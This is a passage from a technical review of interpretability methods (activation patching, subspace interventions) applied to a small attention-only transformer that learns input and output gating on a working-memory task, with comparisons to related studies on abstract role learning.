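A single key can carry both the instruction and the register. Patching the whole key replaces everything that differs between two runs, so it cannot show where in the key each piece of information lies. For that, researchers change the activity only along certain directions, which together form a subspace. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, describe a common version called distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues developed. It combines the activity $h$ from a target run and a source run:

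$$\hat{h} = W^{-1}\left[(I - D)\,W h_{\text{target}} + D\,W h_{\text{source}}\right]$$

The matrix $W$ rewrites the activity in new coordinates, $D$ is a matrix of zeros and ones that selects which coordinates to take from the source, and the inverse of $W$ converts the result back. $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Researchers train $W$, but not the model, so that swapping the selected coordinates produces the answer their hypothesis predicts. They then test $W$ on new inputs.

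Because the search rewards the predicted answer, it may find directions that can produce that answer but that the model does not normally use. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, avoid training on the answer. They collect keys that match a query on one feature, such as a role, and keys that do not, while holding other features constant. The difference in how queries and keys vary together reveals the directions for that feature:

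$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q k^\top \mid \text{match}] - \mathbb{E}[q k^\top \mid \text{mismatch}]$$

In a small model with two known features, swapping the keys' coordinates in both subspaces moved all the attention from one item to another. Swapping random subspaces of the same size had much less effect. The method works less well when a head has too few dimensions and several features share them. Researchers also still have to decide in advance what counts as a feature.

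### Unnatural activity

All these interventions can put a model into a state it would never reach by itself. Grant and colleagues give a geometric example. Suppose the natural activity of two neurons fills a disc of radius $r$. The points $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ both lie on its edge, but taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc at a distance of $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre. Grant and colleagues also found unnatural activity when they used three common methods, including distributed alignment search.

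This is harmless if later layers respond as they normally would. But it can activate a pathway the model doesn't otherwise use, which might even produce the predicted answer for the wrong reason. Patching only a head's keys carries some of this risk. The patched key comes from a real run but is paired with a value from a different run, and that combination may never occur naturally.

Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by penalizing activity unlike the model's own during the search, and the intervention stayed as accurate as before. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, has a simpler check. It records the range of a component's normal activity and flags patches that fall too far outside it, especially those that also have a large effect.

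### Several circuits for one behaviour

A successful patch does not rule out other explanations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes networks small enough for researchers to check every candidate explanation. In these networks, several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations.

Yavuz found something similar in three language models with two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Copying the activity of 12 neurons from the first step ("Which country?") often changed the answer from Paris to France. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons for each question. In 17 of the 28 cases where copying all 12 changed the model's preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone.

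Researchers can respond by testing alternatives and by claiming only that a circuit is sufficient, unless they have shown that no other circuit works. A claim about keys and queries is less vulnerable to this problem than a claim about one particular head, because it can be true even if several heads share the function.

### What would show that a head is specialised

A specialised head should have a causal effect on one function, have little effect on others and play the same role on new inputs. In Huang's experiment, five heads in GPT-2 small met one of these conditions but failed another. Huang chose the heads using half of the word lists and tested them on the other half. Removing them lowered the log-probability of the right word by an average of 0.41 per head, compared with 0.03 for random heads. But it also lowered the log-probability of the right answer to the sums by about 0.27.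 The gap between the two tasks was not reliably larger than for random heads, and it shrank in a larger repeat. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the selected heads did pass this test.

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) claims that ablation studies "conclusively demonstrate" that heads specialise. Its best example is induction heads, which continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Removing them makes a model worse at learning from examples in its prompt but leaves other abilities intact. This is good evidence that induction heads are specialised, but it doesn't settle whether heads in general are. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) found some "general-purpose" heads that could improve a model's performance on several translation problems. In image models, *Causal Interpretation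 of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) found that useful activity was hardly more concentrated within heads than within random groups of dimensions, so the head may not always be the right unit to study.

Researchers can also test whether a head plays the same role on new inputs. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) reports that the role of one head identified by Yu, Merullo and Pavlick did not carry over well to a wider range of subjects, and that the heads they identified were closely tied to geography. But a consistent effect on new inputs is not enough to establish what a component does. The neurons in Yavuz's capital-city experiment had the same effect on new questions, even though they seemed to carry no information about any of those questions.

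If a head acts as an input gate, changing the relevant key should affect whether the model can find an item, but not which register it looks for. This should also hold for new sequences and new combinations of symbol and register. The Brown group's model has only two heads per layer, so there are few other heads to compare, and researchers would have to patch each one separately to test whether it is specialised.

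## What did a small transformer learn on a working-memory task?

The Brown group's central result comes from one small transformer that answered every test question correctly. Its first layer gathers the parts of each trial at the position of that trial's symbol. Its second layer uses this gathered information to find the symbol that the relevant register currently holds. When the researchers altered the keys of a stored item, the model no longer found it. When they altered the query, the model found the item in the other register instead.

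Traylor and colleagues published this analysis in the peer-reviewed proceedings of the Cognitive Science Society's 2024 meeting. Soni and colleagues include it in their extended version, a manuscript dated 15 April 2026 with no journal listed.

### The model and its training

The model has two layers with two attention heads each. It has no feedforward step (also called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) and no layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream in most transformers. After the second layer, one matrix converts the residual stream into a logit for each token. Apart from computing attention weights, the model can therefore only add vectors and multiply them by fixed matrices. This restriction matters for explaining how the model compares two symbols.

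Each token starts as the sum of a vector for the token itself and a vector for its position in the sequence. The position vector gives the model a direct way to tell recent trials from older ones.

The training set had 100,000 sequences, each with ten trials of four tokens: instruction, register, symbol and answer. The model went through them 60 times and was tested on a separate set of 1,000 sequences. Training penalised it only for wrong "same" and "different" predictions. From this signal alone, it had to learn where to store a symbol and which trials to attend to, much as PBWM has to learn its gates from the reward for its answers. At each prediction, the model's input contains the correct answers to all earlier trials, so one mistake doesn't lead to others.

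After trying a few training settings, the researchers chose to analyze a model with a perfect test score. Some models that started from other random weights scored lower.

A perfect score is well beyond the 80% of the best shortcut, which looks for any other Store trial with the same register and symbol. The researchers also report a recall of 0.85 for this rule. Recall is the share of trials with a given correct answer that a rule gets right, and the 0.5 they report for always answering "different" implies that they averaged it over the two answers. Since about a third of the correct answers are "same", the two recalls must satisfy

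$$\frac{r_{\text{same}} + r_{\text{diff}}}{2} = 0.85, \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}\,r_{\text{same}} + \tfrac{2}{3}\,r_{\text{diff}} = 0.80$$

The solution is $r_{\text{same}} = 1.0$ and $r_{\text{diff}} = 0.7$. The shortcut therefore gets nearly every "same" trial right and about 30% of the "different" trials wrong. To avoid these errors, a model has to find the latest Store trial for the register, not just any Store trial with the right symbol.

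### The first layer gathers each trial in one place

Each trial consists of an instruction, a register and a symbol, in three separate positions. The first layer combines them at the last position, the symbol's. From there, its heads put 85.8% of their attention on the relevant tokens of the same trial and 14.2% on other trials. After this layer, the residual stream at Sym5 in "Store Reg0 Sym5" contains the instruction, register and symbol, so a single second-layer key can reflect all three.

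The model also gathers the same information one token later, at the position of the answer. Soni and colleagues call this a quirk of training and report that further experiments, which they do not describe, found that it did not affect their analysis. The copy could act as a backup, like the backup heads in GPT-2 small. But the key patches described below changed the answer every time, so either the copy does not affect the answer or the patches covered it too.

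### The second layer finds the stored symbol

At the current symbol, the second-layer heads put 70.2% of their attention on the trial that last stored something in the current register. Averaged over the test set, their attention also strongly favors Store trials and the correct register.

| Where the attention goes | Share |
|---|---|
| First layer: relevant tokens of the same trial | 85.8% |
| First layer: other trials | 14.2% |
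| Second layer: trial last stored in the current register | 70.2% |
| Second layer: everything else | 29.8% |
| Second layer: Store trials | 86.8% |
| Second layer: Ignore trials | 0.4% |
| Second layer: trials with the current register | 92.5% |
| Second layer: trials with the other register | 3.3% |

The second-layer attention shares cannot all be percentages of the same total. Every trial is either Store or Ignore, and together these two groups receive 87.2%, but trials with the current register, which are only a subset, receive 92.5%. One count may include the current trial while the other excludes it, but neither paper explains the discrepancy. The contrasts are large enough to hold despite this uncertainty. Store and Ignore trials are equally common in the data, so the low share for Ignore trials is not due to rarity.

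In the gate equation for PBWM, an ideal output gate has $o_k = 1$ for one stripe and 0 for the rest, but in this model's readout about 30% of the attention goes elsewhere. The model can still be right every time because its answer depends only on which of two logits is larger. Attention alone does not show what a model uses, so the case for gates depends on the patches.

### Changing the keys

In every patch, the changed signal came from both first-layer heads and went to both second-layer heads. The researchers illustrate the method with a sequence whose first three trials are "Store Reg0 Sym5", "Store Reg1 Sym3" and "Store Reg1 Sym4". In the fourth trial, the model must say whether Reg1 holds Sym4. It does, so the correct answer is "same". The next table lists the changes they made to this sequence, where each change reached the second layer, and what the model then did.

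| Change to the input | Patched part | Symbol the model finds | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Sym4, from trial 3 | same |
| Trial 3: Store becomes Ignore | Keys | Sym3, from trial 2 | different |
| Trial 3: Reg1 becomes Reg0 | Keys | Sym3, from trial 2 | different |
| Trial 2: Reg1 becomes Reg0 | Keys | Sym4, from trial 3 | same |
| Trial 4: Reg1 becomes Reg0 | Query | Sym5, from trial 1 | different |
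| Trial 4: Reg1 becomes Reg0, and trial 1: Sym5 becomes Sym4 | Query and keys | Sym4, from trial 1 | same |

Soni and colleagues report that such patches had the expected effect in 100% of cases. The first patch tested input gating by replacing the keys of trial 3, a Store trial, with those of an Ignore trial. The rest of the model's activity came from the original run. With the new keys, the model no longer attended to trial 3 and went back to the symbol that Reg1 had held before. Closing the gate thus meant making an item impossible to find, as one would expect in an architecture that cannot delete anything from its key-value cache.

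The second key patch changed the stored trial's register instead of its instruction. Attention again moved to the earlier item, in every test example. This shows that the keys also encode the register, so the input gate determines both whether an item is stored and where.

The patch to trial 2 serves as a control. Trial 3 has already replaced the contents of Reg1 when the model reaches the question, so the register of trial 2 no longer matters. With this patch, attention stayed on trial 3 and the answer did not change. If patching a key simply disrupted the model, the answer would probably have changed here too.

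These patches show that the model stops finding a moved item under its old register. No reported experiment moves an item to the other register and then tests recall from that register, which would show directly whether the model finds the item there. It probably would, because attention in the unpatched model normally finds items under whichever register their keys encode.

### Changing the query

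Output gating concerns the current trial. The original item received 74.1% of the attention before the researchers changed the trial's register and patched only the query. Attention then moved to the item last stored in the other register, and in every instance the answer changed to fit the new comparison. In the example, the model compared Sym4 with Sym5 and answered "different".

No change to the query made the model attend to an Ignore trial. The model therefore can't retrieve an item that the input gate has blocked, whichever register it looks for. Changing the current instruction in the query had no effect on attention either. This makes sense because the model has to answer before it carries out the instruction, so Store and Ignore require the same lookup.

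Changing the current symbol in the query also had no effect on attention. Soni and colleagues find this notable because the model could have used a different strategy, such as attending to every earlier symbol that matches the current one.

The results show that keys alone can carry a change of instruction or role and that queries alone can carry a change of target. Neither paper reports patching the values, so the results do not show what the values contribute, although they are the natural place for the identity of the stored symbol.

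### A constructed example

A simple scoring rule reproduces this pattern. The rule and its numbers are invented, and nobody has extracted them from the trained model. For each earlier trial, the score is

$$s = 20\,[\text{Store}] + 20\,[\text{same register}] + 2 \times \text{trial number}$$

where a bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose memory contains these four trials:

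1. Store Reg0 A
2. Store Reg1 B
3. Store Reg0 C
4. Ignore Reg0 D

The next trial queries Reg0. C scores $20 + 20 + 6 = 46$, and A, the item C replaced, scores $20 + 20 + 2 = 42$. After the softmax, the gap of 4 gives C about 98% of the attention and A about 2%. The ignored item D is the most recent, but it scores only $20 + 8 = 28$.

| Item | Query for Reg0 | Same query, C's key changed to Ignore | Same query, C's key changed to Reg1 | Query for Reg1, keys unchanged |
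|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42 | **42** | **42** | 22 |
| B | 24 | 24 | 24 | **44** |
| C | **46** | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| D | 28 | 28 | 28 | 8 |

Changing C's key to Ignore lets the model find A, the previous contents of Reg0. Changing the query to Reg1 lets the model find B without changing any keys. Changing C's key to Ignore or to Reg1 gives the same result in this table because both remove C from Reg0. If the next trial queried Reg1, however, an ignored C would score 6 and get almost no attention, while a C stored in Reg1 would score 46 and beat B.

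The last term in the rule ensures that the newest entry wins. It must not outweigh the other two, or a recent Ignore trial could beat an older Store trial. In a sequence of ten trials, at most nine come before the current one, so the largest advantage from recency is $2 \times 8 = 16$, which is less than 20.

The rule also has to leave out the current trial. A transformer's mask lets a position attend to itself, and on a Store trial the current key would match the current query perfectly. The model would then compare the symbol with itself and always answer "same". A trained model needs some way to discount its own position, and the vectors that encode position could provide one. PBWM avoids the same problem by reading a stripe before updating it.

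Trained attention can work by adding up matches in this way. *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose* (2022) analyses a model with one layer, one head and no feedforward step. The model has to find an object in a small grid from a command such as "red cylinder". Each cell's score gets one large term for each attribute that matches, so a red cylinder gets two, while a blue cylinder or a red circle gets one. The researchers built a score matrix by hand on this principle, and the matrix the model had learned showed the same pattern of large entries. The task had no Store or Ignore instruction and no updates, so it is a precedent for the additive score but not for the gates.

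### Keys and queries, or separate heads?

One might object that keys and queries cannot be separate gates, because attention always depends on both. The score can be written as

$$q_i \cdot k_j = x_i^\top\, W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j$$

so only the product of the two matrices matters. If $M$ is any invertible matrix, replacing $W_Q$ with $M W_Q$ and $W_K$ with $(M^{-1})^\top W_K$ changes every query and key but none of the scores.

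Soni and colleagues accept that keys and queries are always both involved, and argue that the same is true of the brain's input and output gates, since an item must enter memory before it can be read out. The important point, in their view, is that changing keys and queries separately has different effects. Patching a key hides an item, while patching a query leaves the items unchanged and directs attention to a different one.

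The reply is convincing but incomplete, because the architecture explains part of the separation. The keys of earlier trials cannot depend on the current register, so a model that selects by register at this point has to do so through the query. The result for the keys is more informative, because this model could have filtered out ignored symbols through the values or the query instead, but the keys were enough.

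The experiments also don't show whether each gate has its own head. Soni and colleagues write that key and query patches have distinct effects "even within the same attention head", but their experiments cannot establish this, because every patch covered both heads of a layer. The effect of the key patch might come mainly from one second-layer head and the effect of the query patch from the other. Or both heads might do the same thing, or one might do the whole lookup while the other does something else. A diagram in the 2024 paper shows a single first-layer head as the sender, which could suggest that heads were tested individually, but according to the text, the sender was always both heads.

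Researchers could test whether each gate has its own head by patching the keys of one second-layer head at a time, then the queries. If each gate had its own head, the key patch would work in only one head and the query patch only in the other. If both heads handled both gates, each patch would have a partial effect in either head.

The distinction also affects the comparison with the brain. Soni and colleagues liken stripes, the memory addresses in PBWM, to attention heads in one passage and to keys in another. Their patches are relevant to the comparison with keys, because they show that changing a key changes the address at which the model can find an item. The comparison with heads would require evidence that different heads hold different addresses, which the experiments do not provide.

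### How does the model compare two symbols?

After finding the stored symbol, the model has to decide whether it equals the current one. In many transformers the feedforward step could do this, but the Brown group's model has no such step. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (2024) gives a construction for checking whether the two halves of a sequence differ. Attention copies each item's partner to its position, and a feedforward step compares the two.

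Suppose the second layer brings in the stored symbol $b$ and the model simply adds its contribution to that of the current symbol $a$. If $D$ is again the logit for "same" minus the logit for "different", then

$$D(a, b) = u(a) + v(b)$$

Now take two symbols, A and B. To answer correctly, the model needs $D(A,A)$ and $D(B,B)$ to be positive and $D(A,B)$ and $D(B,A)$ to be negative. But

$$D(A,A) + D(B,B) = u(A) + u(B) + v(A) + v(B) = D(A,B) + D(B,A)$$

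The left side would have to be positive and the right side negative, which is impossible. Whatever $u$ and $v$ are, the model gets at least one of the four combinations wrong. Moving the threshold does not help, because $u$ can already include any constant. Gong makes the same point about models with one attention layer, explaining that equality is not additive and resembles exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

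If the model's attention weights at the current position are the same for every current symbol, the symbol affects the answer only through fixed matrices and sums, so the output takes this additive form. Earlier positions cannot change this, because the mask prevents them from depending on the current symbol. Since the model answers every test question correctly, its attention in at least one layer must depend on the current symbol.

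This seems to contradict the finding that changing the current symbol in the query had no effect on attention. The likely explanation is that the patch changed only the signal from the first-layer heads. The current symbol also reaches the second layer directly, because its own vector is part of the residual stream from the start, and the patch left that vector unchanged. The patch therefore tested only what the first-layer heads pass on about the symbol, not whether the symbol affects attention through the direct route.

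The first layer could do part of the comparison, since some of the 14.2% of its attention that goes to other trials might go to earlier occurrences of the same symbol. But first-layer keys at a symbol's position contain neither the register nor the instruction, so this layer cannot determine whether the earlier symbol is the one the register now holds. The second layer seems more likely to make the comparison because it has all the necessary information. Since it is also the last layer, nothing after it can compare the retrieved symbol with the current one, so the comparison would have to happen during the lookup, through attention weights that differ between "same" and "different" trials.

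Models can learn to compare items in this way. Gong trained 300 one-layer models with no residual stream or feedforward step on the N-back task. When a fixed mixture of the two positions to be compared replaced their attention, both letters reached the output, but sensitivity fell to within 0.07 of zero. Models tended to do better the more their attention to the target differed between matches and non-matches (a rank correlation of 0.62). At N = 1, every model attended more to the target when it matched, but at N = 6 only 18% did, and the rest attended less.

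With two layers and a residual stream, Gong's models no longer got worse as N grew. A first-layer head can copy the letter that appeared N positions earlier to the current position, and the second layer can then compare the two letters. The reference-back-2 task makes this harder because the distance to the right item varies with the instructions and registers in between.

The attention figures for the Brown group's model average over "same" and "different" trials, so they don't rule out a comparison during the lookup. If the second-layer heads gave the stored item 90% of their attention on "same" trials and 60% on "different" trials, the average would be about 70%, close to the 70.2% that Soni and colleagues report.

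The two second-layer heads might also share the work. In an invented arrangement, the first head finds the latest Store trial in the current register and outputs its trial number, $p_1$. The second looks for the latest Store trial with the current symbol as well as the current register and outputs that number, $p_2$. If it finds none, it attends to the start of the sequence and outputs 0. The answer then follows from a plain sum:

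$$D = p_2 - p_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}$$

In the constructed example above, the first head finds C and outputs 3 for any question about Reg0. If the current symbol is C, the second head also outputs 3, so $D = 0.5$ and the answer is "same". If the current symbol is A, the second head finds the replaced entry and outputs 1, so $D = -1.5$ and the answer is "different". The symbols B and D were never stored in Reg0, so they give $D = -2.5$. The second head alone would implement the 80% shortcut, and the first head corrects the shortcut's mistakes. There is no evidence that the trained model works like this, but the example shows why testing the heads separately could be useful for more than deciding whether they act as gates.

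Theoretical work also suggests that the number of heads matters. *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation* (2026) describes a result by Viswanathan on computing XOR from two bits, in which one head and two heads differ in what they can do when only a linear classifier follows them. *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads* (Huben and Morris, 2023) proves more generally that attention heads can replace a feedforward step. The construction needs a slightly unusual mask and one head for each hidden unit of that step, so it does not describe a model with four heads. It does show that a lack of feedforward steps does not rule out comparisons of this kind.

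The last patch in the earlier table may be a clue. It redirected the query to Reg0 and changed the symbol in trial 1 from Sym5 to Sym4, after which the model answered "same". Traylor and colleagues say they patched the keys and queries and held everything else constant. If so, the value at trial 1 still came from the run with Sym5, and the new symbol could have affected the answer only through the attention scores. But they do not discuss this, and if the values changed too, any accurate model would also answer "same".

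A more direct test would change the current symbol's vector where it feeds into the second-layer queries and check whether attention shifts. Reporting attention separately for each head, and for "same" and "different" trials, would help show which head makes the comparison.

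## When does gating emerge in training, and when does it not?

The Brown group repeated the training with different starting weights and on simpler tasks to find out when such gates form. Some of the repeat models learned the same gates, while others solved most of the task without clear signs of them. On the simpler tasks, models did not develop the gates they didn't need.

### Twenty random starts

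Soni and colleagues trained 20 new models with the same settings and amount of data but different random seeds, which determine the starting weights. Five answered every test question correctly, and the other 15 scored between 94% and 99.99%. The average, apparently across all 20, was 97.72%, with a standard deviation of 2.03. Even the weakest model scored well above the 80% that the best shortcut achieves.

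The researchers then measured each model's accuracy on the gating subtasks. Traylor and colleagues, who first reported these runs, describe the scoring most fully. They reused two patches from the previous section. For input gating, they changed Store to Ignore in the relevant trial's keys, and for output gating, they changed one register to the other in the current query. They used inputs on which the change should reverse the answer.

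Three of the five perfect models reached 100% on both subtasks less than halfway through training. None of the 15 imperfect models did so that early, and some scored as low as 49%.

A model that did not react to the patch would keep its original answer and score close to zero, so a score of 49% means that the patches changed the answer on about half the examples, not that the model was guessing. In the other half, the information may have travelled by another route. The model in the previous section also gathered each trial's information at the answer token, and a model that relied on this copy could still find a symbol after a patch to the symbol's own key. The test can also overstate success. A patch that only disrupted the lookup might push the model towards "different", the more common answer, and would count as a success wherever "different" was the expected answer. The subtasks therefore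 measure how closely a model resembles the first one. Soni and colleagues leave the question of what the low-scoring models do instead for future work.

Twenty models are few, but the link between gating and accuracy is probably not a coincidence. If early mastery of the subtasks had nothing to do with test accuracy, the chance that all three early learners would be among the five perfect models is

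$$\frac{5}{20}\cdot\frac{4}{19}\cdot\frac{3}{18} \approx 0.009$$

This calculation treats "early" as a sharp criterion, although it was not one, and the researchers may have chosen it after seeing the curves. The other two perfect models show that a model can become perfect without early mastery. A correlation across seeds also does not show whether gates made the models accurate or whether favorable starting weights helped with both gating and accuracy.

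### A sudden change

In many runs, the training loss, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are, fell steeply while both gating scores rose. Soni and colleagues interpret this as the moment the model learned to gate. Models without a steep drop took longer to fit the task and did not reach high gating scores.

The drop may be sudden because the two layers depend on each other. A second-layer head cannot attend more to Store trials until the first layer has written the instruction into their keys, and writing it there has little benefit until a second-layer head uses it. Training may progress slowly until both parts exist in rough form, and then improve them together. But the timing alone does not show that the gates caused the drop, because something else, such as the comparison of the two symbols, could have improved at the same time.

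Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested why a related ability emerges, not just when. They studied Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints (copies saved during training) and ten seeds for each size. One task was to continue a repeated series of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned it, and the others learned it at very different times, with the probability of the right token jumping between one checkpoint and the next. The researchers took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint after the jump and inserted them into the one before it. The earlier model then gained most of the ability, so the lack of these patterns had held it back. The researchers had picked the heads for their effect on the same example, so the recovery may look larger than it would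 on new ones.

Baherwani and colleagues also found that more heads made attention patterns easier to learn on two artificial tasks. The Brown models have only two heads per layer, which might help explain why 15 of 20 seeds fell short. To test the gates directly, researchers could take the second-layer attention patterns from a checkpoint after the drop in loss and insert them into a checkpoint from before it.

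### Tasks that need fewer gates

In the original task, any symbol can appear in either register and with either instruction. O'Reilly and Frank found in 2006 that the advantage of their gated networks over other recurrent networks largely disappears when each symbol always has the same role. Soni and colleagues used this principle to build two "split-set" controls, in which each register has its own set of symbols.

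In the "ignore integrated" version, ignored symbols come from the same two sets. A model still has to distinguish Store from Ignore, because the same symbol can come with either instruction, but the register token is redundant because the symbol already determines the register. In "ignore separated", the ignored symbols form their own set. The symbol then determines the instruction too, so the model can learn to ignore the symbols in that set.

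Models trained on the integrated version did well on the input gating subtask but poorly on output gating. Those trained on the separated version did poorly on both. These models had the same architecture as before, so keys and queries alone are not enough to produce these gates.

The control models may still have used selective readout. Memory still holds two symbols, and a question about Reg0 still requires a comparison with the latest symbol stored there. But the model can find that symbol by looking for the right set of symbols instead of the right register, so it no longer needs to treat the role as separate from the item.

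### Unfamiliar combinations

The patches themselves could also have lowered the scores. Changing a register in a split-set sequence pairs a symbol with a register it never had in training. Similarly, changing Store to Ignore in the separated version pairs a stored symbol with Ignore, which never happens in that version.

| Training task | Store changed to Ignore | Input gating score | Register changed | Output gating score |
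|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | familiar combination | high in models that gate | familiar combination | high in models that gate |
| Ignore integrated | familiar combination | high | new combination | low |
| Ignore separated | new combination | low | new combination | low |

The scores are low exactly when the combination is new, so the results fit two explanations equally well. The models may have had no gate, or they may have had one that failed on activity outside its normal range. Grant and colleagues found that the second problem is common in interventions of this kind.

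A fairer test of output gating would change the current symbol along with the register, so that the new pair is familiar, and then check whether attention moves to the other register's item. To test input gating in the separated version, researchers could replace a stored trial's keys with those of a normal Ignore trial, including its symbol. Soni and colleagues report neither test.

### New pairings of symbol and register

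A further experiment suggests that unfamiliarity is not the whole explanation. Soni and colleagues trained models on the original task but held out some symbols from one of the two registers. They then tested both these models and the split-set models on sequences that mixed familiar and new pairings.

| Training | Accuracy on new pairings | Accuracy on familiar pairings |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of symbols held out | 99.7% | 99.8% |
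| 60% of symbols held out | 95.3% | 99.3% |
| Ignore integrated | 77.2% | 94.6% |
| Ignore separated | 88.6% | 80.8% |

The researchers added the 60% condition because the first comparison was uneven. With 5% held out, each register had 49 symbols in training, compared with 25 in the integrated control. With 60% held out, each register had 35. These counts fit a pool of 50 symbols. If so, 30 symbols in the 60% condition appeared with only one register and 20 with both, and the integrated control would be the extreme case, in which all 50 appeared with only one.

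Those 20 shared symbols seem to make a large difference. They encourage a model to represent the register separately, and the model can then use that representation with the other 30 symbols. Soni and colleagues report that the 60% models robustly learned a gating policy, so a new pairing alone does not make a model with gates fail.

The control models had mastered their own tasks, yet they also made mistakes on familiar pairings in the mixed sequences. One likely reason is that a familiar trial can depend on an earlier trial with a new pairing, so an error on the earlier trial can make the later answer wrong.

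Oddly, the separated models did better on new pairings than on familiar ones. Soni and colleagues take the low score on familiar pairings as a sign of memorisation but do not explain the higher score on new ones. New pairings might call for "different" more often, in which case a model that answers "different" to anything unfamiliar would do well on them without looking anything up. The researchers do not give the balance of answers for each column, so it is hard to know how far 77.2% and 88.6% are above what a simple default would score.

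### A third register

With three registers instead of two, final accuracy was 95.4%, and training for twice as long made no real difference. Compared with the two-register average of 97.72%, which is the right baseline rather than the perfect model, the error rate roughly doubled, from 2.3% to 4.6%.

Soni and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning a gating policy with more addresses, as in the simulations of the brain, rather than to a shortage of storage. The distance to the right item may also contribute. If the task draws instructions and registers evenly, one trial in four stores something in a given register when there are two registers, and one in six when there are three, so the right item tends to be further back with three.

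Models first trained on two registers passed 95% accuracy on three registers within the first few epochs (passes through the training data), and they finished with the highest output gating scores. The other models had the same architecture, so their lower accuracy came from learning rather than from a limit on what such a network can do. Prior training on the split-set control helped much less. Each result is an average over 22 seeds.

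The control rules out extra training time as the main reason for the benefit, but it doesn't rule out a difference in experience, because the first group was trained on every symbol in both registers and the control group on each symbol in only one. Prior training on the 60% version produces gates with fewer symbol-register pairings, so it could help separate the effect of the gates from the effect of that experience.

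### Roles without attention

The Brown experiments vary the task but keep the same kind of network. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) varied both. Their models saw three tokens in the pattern ABA or ABB, then the first two tokens of a new example, and had to supply the third. After "cat dog cat" and "sun map", the answer is "sun". After "cat dog dog" and "sun map", it is "map". The actual tokens were arbitrary, and most of the models had the same size and layout as GPT-2 small.

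To solve this in general, a model has to represent whether the third token fills role A or role B, whatever the token is. Li and Webb tested for such a representation by changing the residual stream $z$ at the third token. They computed its average over many ABA examples and over many ABB examples, then exchanged one average for the other at every layer:

$$z \leftarrow z - \bar z_{\text{ABA}} + \bar z_{\text{ABB}}$$

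The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the model then gives the answer the other rule requires. A high rate means the model uses an abstract role that works across different tokens.

One experiment varied how many tokens always filled the same role during training. The flip rate was 98% when no tokens did and near zero when all of them did. Accuracy on ordinary test prompts stayed near its maximum throughout. This manipulation closely resembles the held-out symbols and the split sets, and had a similar effect.

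Li and Webb measured these flip rates on prompts that reversed the usual roles, so unfamiliar combinations could have lowered them here too. Their experiment on vocabulary size avoids this problem because every token could fill both roles. The flip rate was still 0% with 50 tokens and 5% with 100, but close to 100% with 500 or more. With 100 tokens, training on ten rules instead of two raised the flip rate from 5% to 95%, although the ten rules were also longer. The training curves suggest that the first experiment also used 100 tokens, which would make its 98% hard to reconcile with the 5% here. The measurements may come from different points in training.

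Models with small vocabularies of 50 or 100 tokens first reached high accuracy by using statistics of individual tokens, and their flip rate rose only much later. A model with two layers and two heads skipped this phase. With 50 tokens, its flip rate was already 96.2% when it first became accurate, compared with 0% for the full-size model. Li and Webb suggest that the small model lacked the capacity to learn the statistical solution. If so, the Brown models' small size may have helped them learn abstract roles, and a larger model might take longer to learn them from the same data.

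According to both studies, a model is more likely to learn abstract roles when the data make shortcuts less useful. But Li and Webb's results also suggest that a model can learn such roles even when the task doesn't strictly require them. With a large enough vocabulary, their models handled reversed roles even when every token had filled only one role in training. Memorising thousands of associations was probably harder than learning the rule. A split-set control with thousands of symbols might therefore produce gates even though the register token is redundant, but nobody seems to have tried this.

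The studies differ most on architecture. Li and Webb changed one feature of the transformer at a time and also trained a plain feedforward network without attention.

| Network | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 100% |
| Separate feedforward weights for each position | 100% |
| Same projection for queries, keys and values | 100% |
| Small network in place of the query-key product | about 90% |
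| No attention | 100% |

The network without attention reached 100% in all five runs, though it needed about 40,000 training steps to reach top accuracy, twice as many as the transformer. Results were similar on a second task, in which a sequence such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" calls for the answer "tall". Both the transformer and the network without attention had a flip rate of 100%. When each token in this task was either always an entity or always an attribute during training, the transformer's flip rate fell to 44%.

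Attention is therefore not necessary for learning abstract roles, at least in tasks like these. This is compatible with the Brown group's claim that attention can learn gates, but it weakens the idea that gates appeared because attention is especially suited to them. Soni and colleagues could not test that idea because they trained only transformers.

The tasks differ too much to show whether a network could learn the gates themselves without attention. In Li and Webb's main task, the relevant tokens are always in the same positions, so a feedforward network can learn separate weights for each position. The task has no instructions to ignore a token, and later items never replace earlier ones. In the reference-back-2 task, the correct symbol can be in any earlier trial, depending on all the instructions since then.

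The result for shared projections may not carry over either. If queries and keys use the same matrix $W_s$, the score is symmetric:

$$q_i \cdot k_j = x_i^\top W_s^\top W_s\, x_j = q_j \cdot k_i$$

On an Ignore trial for Reg0, the model has to attend to an earlier Store trial for Reg0, but on a Store trial for Reg0 it has to pass over an earlier Ignore trial. With a shared matrix, these two matches get the same score, apart from any difference due to the position vectors. Extra layers could get around this, but a single lookup like the one in the Brown model would be much harder to learn.

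Li and Webb also reproduced only part of the mechanism that earlier work had found in large language models. Their transformers had heads that convert tokens into abstract roles, but not the two kinds of head that apply a rule to new tokens. Instead, the later layers gradually rotated the residual stream until the right token was in position to become the output. It is still unknown how the network without attention represents roles.

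### Rare errors over long distances

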